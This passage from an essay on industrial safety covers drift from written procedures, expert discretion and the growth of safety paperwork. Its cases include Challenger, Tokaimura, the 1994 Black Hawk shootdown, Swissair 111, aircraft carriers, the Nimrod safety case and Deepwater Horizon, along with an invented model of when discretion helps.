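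Rasmussen concludes that if one trigger had been absent, another would very likely have caused such an accident later. This is hard to check, and he may underrate cheap fixes like the warning lights the company eventually fitted to its other ferries.

### Why the next step looks small

Dekker draws on several earlier studies to explain why drift continues. Rule writers often have the worst case in mind, so on most days the rule seems excessive. Suppose operators of the pumping unit must take ten minutes to open the valve, because on the coldest days a faster start could crack a pipe. On a mild day somebody does it in seven minutes and the pipe is fine. After a few months, trainees learn to do it in seven. The next operator in a hurry takes five, thinking this is only two minutes faster than normal, though it is half the time the rule requires.

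The plant can also count the minutes the shortcut saves, but nobody can directly measure how much safety is lost. Each successful start with the shortcut seems to confirm that the rule was too cautious, but the operators have made no controlled comparison and have not yet tried it on a cold day.

### Challenger

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of "normalization of deviance" in her 1996 study of the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 when O-rings, the seals in its booster rocket joints, failed. *Rasmussen and practical drift* summarises the history. The joints were meant never to fail, but the O-rings had been damaged on 14 of the 24 earlier flights. Engineers tracked the damage, but because it had never led to an accident, people at NASA came to feel that it was not dangerous, and managers approved formal waivers. Unusually cold weather on launch day made the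 O-rings perform worse than before.

NASA's engineers recorded the problem with the seals, and managers signed the exceptions. The group's idea of an acceptable seal changed without anyone having to hide a shortcut.

Twenty-four flights without a disaster were weak evidence that the shuttle was safe. Even if every flight had a one-in-25 chance of disaster, there would be a 38% chance of getting through 24 of them. The damaged seals were better evidence, and they suggested that the shuttle was unsafe. NASA seems to have made a similar mistake before it lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003. Foam had broken off the fuel tank on earlier flights too, and NASA treated it as a maintenance issue.

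### The Black Hawk shootdown

In April 1994 two American F-15 fighters patrolling the no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters and killed all 26 people aboard. Scott Snook, an organisational theorist and former military engineer, used the case to develop the idea of practical drift, "the slow steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". On his account, organisations design rules for moments when their units depend closely on one another. The units usually work more independently, so each one adapts its practice to its own work.

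In *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, Leveson, Allen and Storey explain that one controller on a radar aircraft handled aircraft on the way to the zone and was supposed to hand them over to a second controller when they entered it. Crews did not do this for helicopters, probably because helicopters usually stayed close to the border and two handovers for a short visit seemed wasteful. On the day of the shootdown, the helicopters flew deep into the zone, and the second controller did not know they were there.

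Another departure from the written rule had official approval. Orders required fighters to check the zone for hostile aircraft before any friendly aircraft entered, but the helicopters were exempt because they visited one town near the border so often. Nobody had told the fighter pilots, who believed there were no friendly helicopters in the zone.

Vaughan and Snook describe different sources of danger. At NASA, people repeatedly saw evidence of a fault and accepted it. In Iraq, each group's habits were fairly sensible on their own but dangerous in combination. An outsider who questioned the accepted standard might have helped NASA, while the units in the air operation mainly needed to tell one another what they actually did.

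The shootdown does not fit Snook's definition of drift neatly. Leveson and colleagues found that nobody had written a handover procedure for helicopters, so the controllers were adapting a procedure for other aircraft rather than abandoning one written for helicopters. Snook blamed the missing handover on a broken computer terminal that kept the two controllers apart. Leveson and colleagues reject this, because controllers normally kept control of the helicopters even when they sat side by side. The lead fighter pilot also acted without the approval that the rules of engagement required, and he misidentified the helicopters as Iraqi. Official investigations identified more than 130 mistakes, enough to support several different explanations.

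### Tokaimura, step by step

The accident at Tokaimura, Japan, is easier to follow because investigators recorded dates and quantities. JCO, which processed uranium for nuclear fuel, occasionally made a uranium solution for an experimental reactor called Joyo. About 18.8% of this uranium was uranium-235, the form that splits most readily, while JCO's workers normally handled uranium containing 5% or less.

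When a uranium-235 nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split others. If enough uranium-235 is close together, the chain reaction sustains itself and gives off intense radiation. This state, called criticality, cannot occur in a narrow vessel because too many neutrons escape, but in a wide vessel safety depends on limiting the amount of uranium.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Report on the Preliminary Fact Finding Mission Following the Accident* (1999) describes the approved process. Workers were supposed to dissolve uranium powder in nitric acid in a special tank. The solution then passed through a narrow column, which controlled how much reached a wide precipitation tank. The licence allowed 2.4 kilograms of uranium at a time, but each finished lot contained about 14.5 kilograms in 40 litres, so workers had to combine about six batches into an even mixture. The Nuclear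 Safety Commission's *A Summary of the Report of the Criticality Accident Investigation Committee* (1999), from Japan's official inquiry, concluded that the procedure for doing this was unsuitable.

In 1993, workers began dissolving the powder in ten-litre steel buckets. Nuke Info Tokyo's *JCO Criticality Accident*, an article in a campaign group's newsletter, links the change to delays in making fuel for another reactor, which had upset JCO's schedule. They then mixed the solution in narrow storage columns. The columns were not meant for mixing, but their shape still prevented a chain reaction.

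In 1996, JCO rewrote its work procedure to allow the buckets, without the regulator's permission. *The Tokaï Mura Criticality Accident* (2001), by France's atomic energy commission (CEA), reports that the company's safety group approved the changes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2000) found instead that the manufacturing and quality assurance divisions approved the new manual and the safety division never reviewed it. The NRC's version fits better with the Japanese inquiry, which criticised JCO for not requiring a safety manager's approval. Company spokesmen told the media that JCO had not submitted the manual because it knew the regulator would reject it, so the change was a deliberate decision rather than drift.

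The regulator had little chance of noticing because it had not inspected the plant since 1992. After a fire and explosion at another nuclear facility nearby in 1997, it decided JCO did not need inspecting because the company had reported no incidents.

By September 1999, JCO's profits had dropped, and it had laid off about a third of its staff within the past year. It had also received a new order for the Joyo solution, which it had not made for about three years. Of the three workers on the job, two had never done this work before and one had a few months' experience. They skipped the narrow columns and poured the solution from a bucket straight into the precipitation tank, which was 45 centimetres wide and had a mechanical stirrer. Even JCO's unauthorised manual did not allow this. CEA reports that the supervisor asked a production engineer about the change, and the engineer saw no need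 to consult the safety managers.

The workers poured four batches into the tank on 29 September and three more the next morning. The tank then held about 16.6 kilograms of uranium, nearly seven times the limit, and one worker saw a blue flash. The chain reaction continued for about 20 hours. Two of the three workers later died.

CEA thinks the workers were applying the 16-kilogram limit they knew from uranium with 5% uranium-235. Its analysis supports Rasmussen's point about backup protections. The wide tank would have been safe if the workers had kept to 2.4 kilograms. Even 16.6 kilograms would not have caused the accident without the water in the tank's cooling jacket, which reflected escaping neutrons back into the solution.

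However, the fatal step was a large one. *Criticality Accident at Fuel Fabrication Plant*, a chapter in an American radiation-safety handbook, treats the use of buckets as much the less serious of two departures from the approved process. Years of mixing in buckets and narrow columns had not brought the plant gradually closer to a chain reaction, but they had got JCO used to changing a nuclear process without asking anyone who understood the danger. The workers did not realize how large the last change was, because they had no specific training in criticality. The NRC concluded that they would probably have kept to the limits if they had understood why the limits mattered.

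### Can anyone measure drift before an accident?

Most of the evidence for drift, like the files on air crashes, covers only cases that ended in accidents. Rasmussen cites court reports on Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl, which leave out organisations that faced the same pressures and never had a disaster. The theory is also hard to refute, because any accident can be taken to show that the work crossed the boundary, and a lack of accidents can be explained by saying that it has not crossed it yet. A proper test would measure how far many similar workplaces had moved from their rules, then track which had more accidents.

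In *A feature of safety problem at the nuclear fuel processing plant JCO*, Shimegi tried to measure drift at Tokaimura. He used James Reason's concept of a "safety space", in which an organisation can move towards or away from safety, and took the illegal changes to JCO's manual as a sign of movement. By this measure, JCO clearly moved away from safety. But Shimegi chose the indicator after the accident, and it would have missed the fatal shortcut, which was never in the manual. Using it would also have required someone outside the company to see the manual, which JCO was keeping from the regulator.

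Rasmussen's own proposal is more practical for plants whose hazards engineers understand well. The risk analysis for such a plant assumes that certain defences are working, so inspectors can check each defence directly instead of waiting for accidents. An inspector at Tokaimura could have checked whether the uranium was still in narrow vessels and whether each batch was under 2.4 kilograms, without knowing how close the plant was to disaster. This depends on a good analysis, though, and JCO's licensing review had concluded that a criticality accident was impossible. For less structured work, Rasmussen considered finding the boundaries an unsolved research problem.

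Warning signs also exist in other kinds of work, but people have to act on them. Six months before the shootdown, Black Hawk pilots had complained that fighters were locking their radar onto them too often. A week before it, the air operation held a safety meeting because so many lapses in flight discipline had led to close calls. NASA had a flight-by-flight record of O-ring damage, but it had not set a limit in advance on how much damage should stop the launches.

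### Drift or useful adaptation

The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel argues that variation in how people work usually leads to "drift to success", as they gradually learn to handle uncertainty. Dekker's point about safe flights applies here too, so a manager learns little from counting departures from the written rule. Drift also includes changes in what people regard as risky, which makes it even harder to measure.

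A more useful question is how a departure affects the protection against a particular hazard. Moving the uranium from one narrow vessel to another preserved the protection of the narrow shape, but moving it to a wide tank did not. The two changes looked alike to the workers, who wanted an easier way to mix a solution, but someone who understood criticality could have seen the difference before anyone was hurt. A manager should also ask who else relies on the old practice. The helicopters' exemption did no harm to their crews' own work, but it was dangerous because the fighter pilots did not know about it.

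These questions won't settle every case, because sometimes nobody understands the hazard well enough to answer them. When somebody does, Rasmussen recommends showing workers where the boundary is and letting them practise coping near it. He expects people to use up a wider margin of safety, as he thinks drivers do with anti-lock brakes, and suspects that working close to a known limit may be safer than keeping a large margin that erodes unpredictably. JCO had not posted the mass limits for different grades of uranium. It would have been easy to post the correct limit beside the tank, or to ask the workers, years earlier, why they had started using buckets.

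## When expert discretion keeps work safe, and when it fails

Posting the right limit beside a tank helps when somebody has foreseen the hazard. Otherwise, the people on the spot must decide whether the procedure still makes sense. Dekker calls this a double bind because others may blame them for being inflexible if they follow a procedure that does not fit, and for breaking the rules if they adapt it and fail.

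### A hidden fire and a wildfire

Dekker's main example is Swissair Flight 111, which crashed into the sea off Nova Scotia in September 1998, killing all 229 people aboard. About 53 minutes after leaving New York, the pilots noticed an odd smell and a little smoke in the cockpit. Dekker, relying on a newspaper article, reports that the co-pilot wanted to descend quickly and dump fuel early so that the aircraft would be light enough to land. The captain told him not to descend too fast, insisted on working through the checklists for smoke and fire, and put off the decision about fuel.

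According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Swissair 111 Investigation Report*, the fire was spreading above the ceiling, where the aircraft had no fire detectors, and the pilots thought they had a problem with the air conditioning. The investigators calculated that the crew could not have landed safely at Halifax even if they had set out to do so at the time of their first urgent radio call. These findings do not support the conclusion that a rigid captain overruled an adaptable colleague who could have saved the flight.

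The pilots also lacked the knowledge to adapt well. The lead investigator, quoted in *Swissair 111* (Steenblik, 2003), said that nothing in their training would have alerted them to a fire in that part of the aircraft. No procedure told them to search aggressively for the source of smoke while speeding up their preparations for an emergency landing. Such a procedure might save another crew, since they could follow it without knowing what was burning. The case illustrates the double bind well, but the remedy was largely better rules, along with less flammable materials.

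In 1949 a wildfire overtook a crew of firefighters in Mann Gulch, Montana, and killed thirteen men. Dekker, citing a 1993 study by the organisational theorist Karl Weick, writes that the men who died had followed their organisation's rule of carrying their tools everywhere. Heavy tools slow a man running uphill, so a rule that made sense for ordinary fires became dangerous in this one.

But the men also had a chance to depart from routine. Their foreman, Wagner Dodge, told them to drop their tools. He then set fire to the grass and lay down in the ashes, where the main fire had nothing left to burn. He survived, but none of his crew joined him. They had not learned the technique, and lighting another fire must have looked mad. An expert's improvisation protects a team only if the others understand it, or trust the expert, in time to follow.

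### What carrier crews write down

American aircraft carriers are the best-known example of dangerous work that depends on skill, but their crews used their judgement within written limits. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts spent time aboard several carriers for *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987). They found detailed manuals for single tasks, and written guidelines that amounted to a "book of historical errors", ruling out actions known to end badly. Nobody had fully written down how to fit all the tasks together on a crowded deck, which differed from ship to ship. Dekker cites this study when he describes such work as safe "without procedures altogether", but the study does not go that far.

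Carrier crews also checked one another constantly. When an aircraft lands, cables on the deck catch its hook, and sailors must set four engines below deck to suit its weight and speed. Up to a dozen people may follow these settings over the radio, and they react at once if something sounds wrong. By April 1987 the carrier Enterprise had completed 250,000 such landings, which required about a million settings, and had no record of losing an aircraft because of a wrong one. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had a duty to halt flight operations if he saw danger. His superiors would not punish him if he was wrong, and often congratulated him publicly if he was right.

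Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* cites US Navy figures showing that the number of aircraft destroyed fell from 776 in 1954 to seven in 2015. The figures cover naval aircraft in general and are not adjusted for how much they flew. Angled decks and better landing aids probably explain part of the fall.

The carrier studies have other limits. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that the researchers observed carriers in peacetime, when crews had many ways to delay or divert an aircraft. The opening chapter of *Organizing for Reliability* adds that flight operations are only one part of what a carrier does, so the findings may not hold for the whole ship. Rochlin and colleagues also chose carriers because they were already successful. To learn which habits made them safe, researchers would have to check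 whether organisations with worse records had the same habits.

### A small model of discretion

A simple model illustrates why discretion might work on a carrier and fail elsewhere. All its numbers are invented.

Suppose an expert's job has a written rule. Let *p* be the chance that the rule does not fit the case at hand. Let *h* be the chance that the expert notices and adapts well when it does not fit, and *f* the chance that she departs from the rule when it does. *L1* is the harm from following a rule that does not fit, and *L2* is the harm from departing from one that does.

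Someone who always follows the rule causes an average harm of *p·L1*. An expert with discretion avoids a share *h* of that harm, but her wrong departures add *(1 − p)·f·L2*. Discretion therefore makes the work safer when

*p·h·L1 > (1 − p)·f·L2*

This assumes that an expert who misses the problem or adapts badly does no more harm than she would have by following the rule. The table compares a familiar task with a novel one, assuming that each kind of failure causes one accident.

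| Invented case | *p* | *h* | *f* | Accidents per 1,000 jobs, always following the rule | Accidents per 1,000 jobs, with discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar task | 1% | 90% | 2% | 10 | 21 |
| Novel task, expert as good as before | 30% | 90% | 2% | 300 | 44 |
| Novel task, expert out of her depth | 30% | 20% | 10% | 300 | 310 |

On the familiar task, the expert prevents nine of the ten accidents that following the rule would cause, but she also causes about 20 by departing from it on the 990 jobs it fits. She therefore has about 21 accidents, compared with ten under the rule, even though she is very good at spotting its failures. If she were more careful and wrongly departed from the rule on only 0.5% of the jobs it fits, she would have about six accidents, fewer than under the rule.

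People usually argue for trusting experts on novel tasks because the rule fails so often there. The argument works if the expert's judgment is as good as before. If the novelty confuses her too, her discretion does slightly worse than the rule. Either way there are about 300 accidents in 1,000 jobs, which no responsible organisation would accept. It would be sensible to stop and make the task less novel, for instance by testing it on a small scale.

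The harm from wrongly departing from a rule rarely equals the harm from following a bad one, and the difference can matter more than the expert's skill. Halting flight operations by mistake delays a carrier by a few minutes, while failing to halt them may kill people. If a wrong departure does only a hundredth of the harm of following a bad rule, discretion cuts the harm in the third case from 300 to about 241, even though the problem is beyond the expert's competence. It is therefore reasonable to let a young sailor stop a landing but not change how the ship conducts one. At Tokaimura, departing from the rule was the more harmful mistake. The approved process was slow, but pouring the uranium into a wide tank killed two men, so discretion over that step could hardly have been worth having.

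Nobody knows these probabilities for most jobs, and they affect one another. Pressure to comply lowers both *f* and *h*, because people depart from rules less. Dekker recommends training people to adapt, and cites Goteman's proposal of "controlled shedding", in which an airline decides which tasks pilots should drop first when overloaded and trains them to do it. This narrows the pilot's choice as well as improving it. Dekker acknowledges that it is still unclear how to train people to adapt successfully.

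### When to trust an expert's intuition

Experts often decide by intuition, recognising a situation without being able to say how. Daniel Kahneman had studied how intuition misleads people, and Gary Klein had studied how firefighters and other experts use it well. In a joint 2009 paper, the two psychologists agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. Her surroundings must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and she must have had the chance to learn what those cues mean through long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

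Landing aircraft on a carrier meets both conditions, because sailors repeat the task thousands of times and see each result within seconds. Mixing uranium solution in a wide tank meets neither, because workers get no visible warning or other feedback until the solution goes critical.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a doctor in the early twentieth century who seemed able to tell which patients would develop typhoid. He examined their tongues with his fingers and did not wash his hands between patients, so he was probably giving them the disease he predicted. In dangerous work, people who take shortcuts for years without an accident can similarly come to believe the shortcuts are safe, which is one cause of drift.

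An expert's confidence is a poor guide to her accuracy, because people can be just as confident where they have had no chance to learn. A new case raises *p*, because the rule's author did not foresee it, and can lower *h*, because the expert's experience comes from other cases. If she recognises that the case is new, she has to fall back on knowledge-based performance, and she may misunderstand the problem. She may also fail to notice that it is new, as when the Swissair pilots took the smoke for an air-conditioning problem.

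The navy deals with this by letting crews build up experience before it relies on them. Rochlin and colleagues describe a new carrier whose first crew could not position aircraft on the deck effectively, although the navy had run similar ships for years, partly because the control room's model of the deck lay at right angles to the real one. Even on an established ship, crews returning from a refit spend weeks handling single aircraft, then many more weeks gradually adding others. When the navy cut one carrier's preparation by two weeks to save money, the researchers saw visibly higher risks to people and equipment.

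### Three approaches to risk

How much freedom experts need also depends on whether they can avoid the danger. Vincent and Amalberti (2016), in *Approaches to Safety*, compare three climbers. One climbs only in perfect conditions, another joins a well-prepared team with emergency plans, and the third climbs unknown rock faces and relies on personal skill. Vincent and Amalberti find the same three approaches in industry and health care.

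| Approach | How people stay safe | Who has most control | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra-adaptive | Personal skill in conditions that keep changing | The individual expert | Deep-sea fishing, wartime flying, trauma care |
| High reliability | Prepared teams that adapt procedures together | The group | Firefighting, merchant shipping, planned surgery |
| Ultra-safe | Standard procedures and avoiding exposure to danger | Regulators and supervisors | Airlines, nuclear power, blood transfusion |

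Accidents are far more common in ultra-adaptive work, such as fishing, than in ultra-safe work, such as flying. More rules would not necessarily make fishing as safe as flying, because the two kinds of work face different hazards. Airlines are safe partly because they can refuse to fly, as they did across Europe when a volcano erupted in Iceland in 2010, while a trawler skipper makes his living by going out in conditions that others avoid.

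Vincent and Amalberti argue that each trade can become safer without changing its approach. Fatal accident rates in deep-sea fishing differ by a factor of four between French ship owners and by a factor of nine worldwide. Even the "ultra-adaptive" trades, which rely most on expert judgment, take a core set of procedures seriously. For health care, Vincent and Amalberti recommend identifying the few procedures that staff must always follow, because hospitals have far more procedures than anyone can know.

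The same people may need different approaches at different times. Fighter pilots follow strict rules in peacetime and improvise in war, and some keep improvising after they come home. An emergency surgery team may work as a well-prepared group on a Tuesday morning but have to rely on individual skill on a Sunday night, when it is short of staff. Some of this improvisation is avoidable. Hospitals cause constant disruption when they use the same team for planned and emergency operations, and separate teams would make both kinds of work more predictable. A manager who sees staff improvising should therefore ask whether the work requires it or poor planning causes it.

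### Safety-II and guided adaptability

Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015) make a broader case for adaptation in *From Safety-I to Safety-II*. They use "Safety-I" for the familiar view that safety means as few things as possible going wrong, usually pursued by finding the cause of each failure and removing it or putting up a barrier. "Safety-II" means that as many things as possible go right. On this view, things usually go right because people adjust their work to the conditions, so an organisation should study ordinary work and make those adjustments easier.

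If a task fails once in 10,000 attempts, an investigator who looks only at failures ignores 9,999 successes. Studying those successes would provide information that accident files lack, but it would not prove that they happened because people adapted. Good equipment, generous safety margins and sensible procedures also contribute to success, and an observer may notice them less because they involve less visible skill.

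The engineer David Woods and others have developed a related approach called guided adaptability. In his chapter of Le Coze and Journé's volume, Woods contrasts organisations that "plan and conform" with those that "plan and revise". He expects every plan to go out of date, and he thinks pressure to comply hides this by making people conceal their workarounds. But he still wants plans, because people need to know what should be happening to notice when something is wrong.

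*Safety II professionals* (Provan, Woods and colleagues, 2020) describes what an organisation would have to do. It would look for future problems, keep spare people and equipment for surprises, share information across departments, and keep learning how people actually work. When an operation got too close to danger, managers would temporarily relax their production targets. Safety staff would watch ordinary work to understand it rather than to catch violations. Some of this costs money on days when nothing goes wrong, and Provan and colleagues acknowledge that organisations tend to cut spare capacity in the name of efficiency.

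### Leveson's objections

The engineer Nancy Leveson, who has worked on safety for forty years and helped write the reports on the Columbia and Deepwater Horizon accidents, thinks Safety-II is "a giant step backward". In *Safety III* (2020), she argues that Hollnagel misrepresents safety analysis by suggesting it assumes designers can foresee everything that might go wrong. She says she has never met an engineer who believed this, and that engineers routinely talk about "unknown unknowns". She also says he confuses workplace safety with the safety of engineered systems such as aircraft, which people manage very differently.

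Her charge is convincing for aerospace engineering, the field she knows best, but Safety-I resembles much of what safety departments do in ordinary companies. Provan and colleagues cite a survey of 5,495 safety professionals in 12 countries, in which more than 60% of respondents in every country checked compliance with procedures. So Hollnagel may have described a real habit but attributed it to too many people.

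Leveson's second objection is that Safety-II's remedy concentrates almost entirely on the behaviour of operators. She thinks flexibility and resilience are important, but that engineers must build them into the whole system. In air traffic control, for example, Leveson and colleagues explain that designers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft well apart, so a controller usually has time to correct a mistake before it endangers anyone. In terms of the model, good design reduces the harm from both kinds of failure, so the controller's judgement does not have to be perfect.

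Supporters of Safety-II have partial answers to Leveson, although the papers discussed here were not replies to her. Hollnagel and colleagues had already recommended combining Safety-II with the older view, which they accepted still suits many problems. Provan and colleagues say that guided adaptability builds on central control, and they want managers to provide spare resources instead of leaving workers to cope. These positions are closer to Leveson's, but they also make Safety-II less distinctive. She finds it frustrating that Hollnagel criticises established methods for 200 pages and then recommends keeping them.

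People still disagree about whether organisations should pay engineers to remove hazards or pay for people who can cope with them. Removing a hazard seems better when engineers understand it, since a machine guard still works when the operator is tired. When they don't understand it, people will have to cope with whatever the design missed, and the organisation needs to prepare them.

### What anyone has tested

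Direct evidence that Safety-II or guided adaptability reduces accidents is hard to find. Provan and colleagues reviewed existing research and proposed a new role for safety staff, but did not test it. Woods acknowledges that his methods are less mature than older ways of designing organisations. But Provan and colleagues also report no compelling evidence that safety professionals, as they work now, improve safety.

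Experts sometimes depart from procedures because they think it is safer. *Rethinking the Role of Non-Compliance in Complex Operational Systems* (Slater, Nomoto and Steen, 2025) cites a thesis by Ankersø and Nielsen, who surveyed 39 European airline pilots. In the previous year, 43% had deliberately departed from standard procedures occasionally or frequently, and they gave safety as the reason for nearly a third of these departures. Of the pilots who had departed from procedures, 53% said they had been in situations where strict compliance would have reduced safety margins.

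These percentages represent about 17 and nine pilots, and nobody checked whether the pilots were right about the margins. The pilots said most departures had some other reason, so an airline could not safely assume that a pilot who breaks a rule has spotted a flaw in it. They had formally reported only about a third of the departures they made for safety, so the airlines were missing information about which procedures did not fit and could not examine the pilots' judgement.

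A better test would use a flight simulator, so researchers wouldn't have to wait for crashes. Crews would face surprise emergencies, including some that the checklist doesn't fit, and half the crews would first be trained in when to depart from a checklist. Counting both kinds of failure would give rough values for *h* and *f*, and would show whether training pilots to spot a bad checklist also makes them quicker to abandon a good one.

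## How rulebooks grow and give false assurance

An airline that learns why its pilots depart from a procedure could correct the procedure, but organisations more often add to it. *Employees* (Dekker, 2014) quotes a 2001 estimate by the safety researcher René Amalberti that aviation was gaining more than 200 new policies, rules and pieces of guidance a year, although its safety record had stopped improving. Amalberti thought that nobody really knew which of them kept aircraft safe, so nobody dared remove the old ones.

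### Why rules accumulate

Accidents lead to new rules even when nobody broke an existing one. Hale and colleagues observe that investigators tend to describe such an accident as exposing a gap in the rules, which regulators then fill with an action rule. Action rules have so many exceptions that another accident eventually exposes another gap.

Removing a rule is much harder to justify than adding one. According to *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it*, a page by the safety software company myosh, the 2018 study that introduced the term "safety clutter" found that none of the organisations it examined demanded evidence before adding a safety activity. A manager who wants to remove one has to show that it does no good, which is nearly impossible if the accident it guards against happens once in twenty years.

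The time a form takes up is easy to overlook. If 200 workers each spend ten minutes a week on it, the company loses about 1,500 hours a year, close to one full-time job. But no worker loses enough time to complain, and managers get no thanks for scrapping the form.

Managers also write procedures to protect themselves. A written instruction is evidence that the company told its workers what to do, even if the workers already knew. An operational manager at a Norwegian fish farm told researchers that "one gets hung" if something goes wrong during a task with no procedure.

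Auditors add to the pressure because they can read a company's documents in a few days but cannot watch all its work. According to a count Dekker cites, the number of companies with certified health and safety systems in 116 countries rose from 26,222 in 2006 to 56,251 in 2009. Contractors answer to several clients at once, and each client may send a safety questionnaire asking for different information.

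Rules also spread to places where they make little sense. Dekker quotes an Australian who surveys wildlife for environmental impact studies and has to wear a hard hat in treeless fields, with long sleeves buttoned at the wrist. Dekker points out that the outfit could bring on heat stroke sooner in that climate.

### When governments write fewer rules

American businesses had to comply with 165,000 pages of federal regulations in 2011, covering safety and everything else, but a company's rulebook can also grow when the state writes fewer rules. In *How deregulation can become overregulation*, Størkersen, Thorvaldsen and colleagues studied fish farming and coastal shipping in Norway. Regulation in both industries requires companies to have a safety management system that documents their risks and hazardous tasks, but largely lets them decide what goes in it. In 2017 the researchers interviewed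 35 people at seven salmon-farming companies and ten ship's officers at six shipping companies.

The regulations were fairly simple, but the companies' systems were not. Shipowners with small profit margins bought ready-made systems from consultants, often written for larger vessels doing more complicated work. One chief officer had to replace a few simple sheets with 23 binders, though the crew later cut the system down. Another said an auditor had faulted his ship for not planning each voyage, although the crew did plan its voyages, which were all the same. The company has to "close" such a finding, and the easiest way is often to add a procedure, which will also satisfy the auditor next time.

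Salmon farms had more money, but insurers, private certifiers, shareholders and the media all watched them. The certifiers and insurers required procedures beyond the state's. A manager responsible for one company's safety system said few people had read its procedures, and that he or she had never really expected them to.

Størkersen and colleagues conclude that light regulation leads to heavy internal rules when managers fear blame and auditors demand documents. The interviews make this believable, but they don't show how common it is. The researchers used only what interviewees said about excessive rules, and they acknowledge that this makes the material one-sided. They also didn't compare these companies with similar ones under detailed state rules, and those companies might have produced just as much paperwork.

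Some of the extra rules were also useful. One fish farm manager thought the company's equipment standards, stricter than the government's, were best for the workers. A ship's officer said an internal audit had found everything he and a colleague no longer noticed, which is the kind of check a crew needs when its practice has drifted.

Still, the study should worry governments that hope to cut paperwork by replacing detailed rules with goals. A company told to have "adequate" procedures does not know how many are enough, and it is safer for its managers to guess too high. Regulators could help by saying what evidence they will accept. For example, Størkersen and colleagues note that the regulations allow several kinds of documentation, but companies and auditors usually take "documentation" to mean text.

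### Safety work and the safety of work

*Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) helps separate paperwork that protects people from paperwork that doesn't. Safety work is what an organisation does mainly to manage safety, such as holding safety meetings, writing risk assessments and investigating incidents. The safety of work is the prevention of injury. A risk assessment that leads a crew to shore up a trench contributes to both, but if the crew would have dug the trench the same way without it, the assessment is only safety work.

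Organisations can easily count safety meetings and assessments, but injuries prevented are extremely hard to measure. Rae and Provan argue that evidence of safety work therefore takes the place of evidence that the work itself is safe. They accept that a company may still need some safety work that prevents no injuries, because it would not be allowed to operate if it could not convince its clients and regulators that it was doing enough.

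*Smoke screen safety*, a critical blog post, summarises a model of four kinds of safety work. Social safety work affirms that people value safety, demonstrated safety work proves it to outsiders, administrative safety work sets and follows requirements, and physical safety work changes the workplace. The post argues that safety is about helping people tackle risk, not about any of these. That seems unfair to physical safety work, since a guard on a machine protects people whether or not anyone helps them think about risk. But safety departments may do less physical safety work than any other kind. Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, found that safety professionals concentrated on the other three kinds and often could not say what a task was meant to achieve.

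Safety clutter is safety work that builds up without making operational work safer. The 2018 study identified three ways it arises: organisations duplicate an activity, apply a rule where it isn't relevant (such as making office staff follow the precautions for field crews), or specify something simple in so much detail that it becomes a burden.

*Safety clutter* (Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, 2026) refined the idea, drawing on three day-long discussions with 29 construction safety experts and about 200 hours on 11 building sites. It distinguishes pure clutter, which has little value however well people do it, from conditional clutter, which would be useful if it were shorter, easier to find or better suited to the job. A manager should scrap the first kind but repair the second, since a forty-page lifting plan, for example, may contain a figure needed to keep a crane upright.

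### How a document comes to stand for the hazard

Clutter wastes time, but paperwork is more dangerous when it convinces managers that they have controlled a hazard that is still uncontrolled. In *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, Rae and Alexander call it "probative blindness" when safety activities provide unjustified assurance.

False assurance usually develops gradually. Managers cannot see a hazard directly, so they ask for a document or number that represents it. Producing a satisfactory document or number then becomes the task. Finally, managers who were not involved take the result as evidence that the hazard is under control.

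This happened with the safety case for the RAF Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that something is safe enough for a particular use, and researchers have proposed similar documents for training AI models. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely escaped and ignited on a very hot air duct. The danger had existed for decades, and the Ministry of Defence had a good chance to find it when the manufacturer, BAE Systems, prepared the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005.

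Many of the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had been flying for some thirty years, so they set out to document its safety rather than look for ways the aircraft might kill its crew. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, yet gave the ministry the impression that the work was complete. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, did not check the work properly. The ministry's project team then closed the remaining hazards itself, and rated the risk of a fire at the duct as tolerable.

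The completed safety case gave the ministry no reason to send someone to look at the duct. The duct would have been just as hot without the document, but the ministry might have sent someone if it had known that nobody had properly examined the danger. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have them written in-house. He proposed calling them "risk cases" so that people would begin with the dangers.

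The safety record of the oil rig Deepwater Horizon was misleading. In April 2010 the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the rig and killed 11 workers. According to *Examining the asymptote in safety progress* (Dekker and Pitzer, 2015), this followed six years supposedly free of incidents and injuries. Such a record is good evidence that a crew avoids falls and crushed fingers, but weak evidence that it can prevent a blowout. Preventing blowouts depends on controlling the pressure in the well, and a rig can go for years without one even if its pressure control is poor.

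Visiting VIPs were on the Deepwater Horizon rig hours before the explosion. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins judged that things were going seriously wrong in front of them, including in a pressure test, and that they didn't investigate because of limits they had set themselves. Dekker and Pitzer think he was judging with hindsight. They have a point about the visitors, who did not know a disaster was coming, but BP had already said in 2008 that it had "too many risk processes", which had become too cumbersome to manage effectively.

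### Fewer reports, more deaths

Dekker and Pitzer also cite a study of Finnish construction and manufacturing from 1977 to 1991, in which lower incident rates went with higher death rates. The correlation was −0.82, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. They describe the study as a comparison of construction sites, but most sites have no deaths in a given year, so a correlation this strong more likely comes from comparing whole years or larger groups. If so, changes in the amount or type of building work could explain part of the correlation. They mention similar research finding that passengers ran a higher risk of death on airlines that reported fewer incidents.

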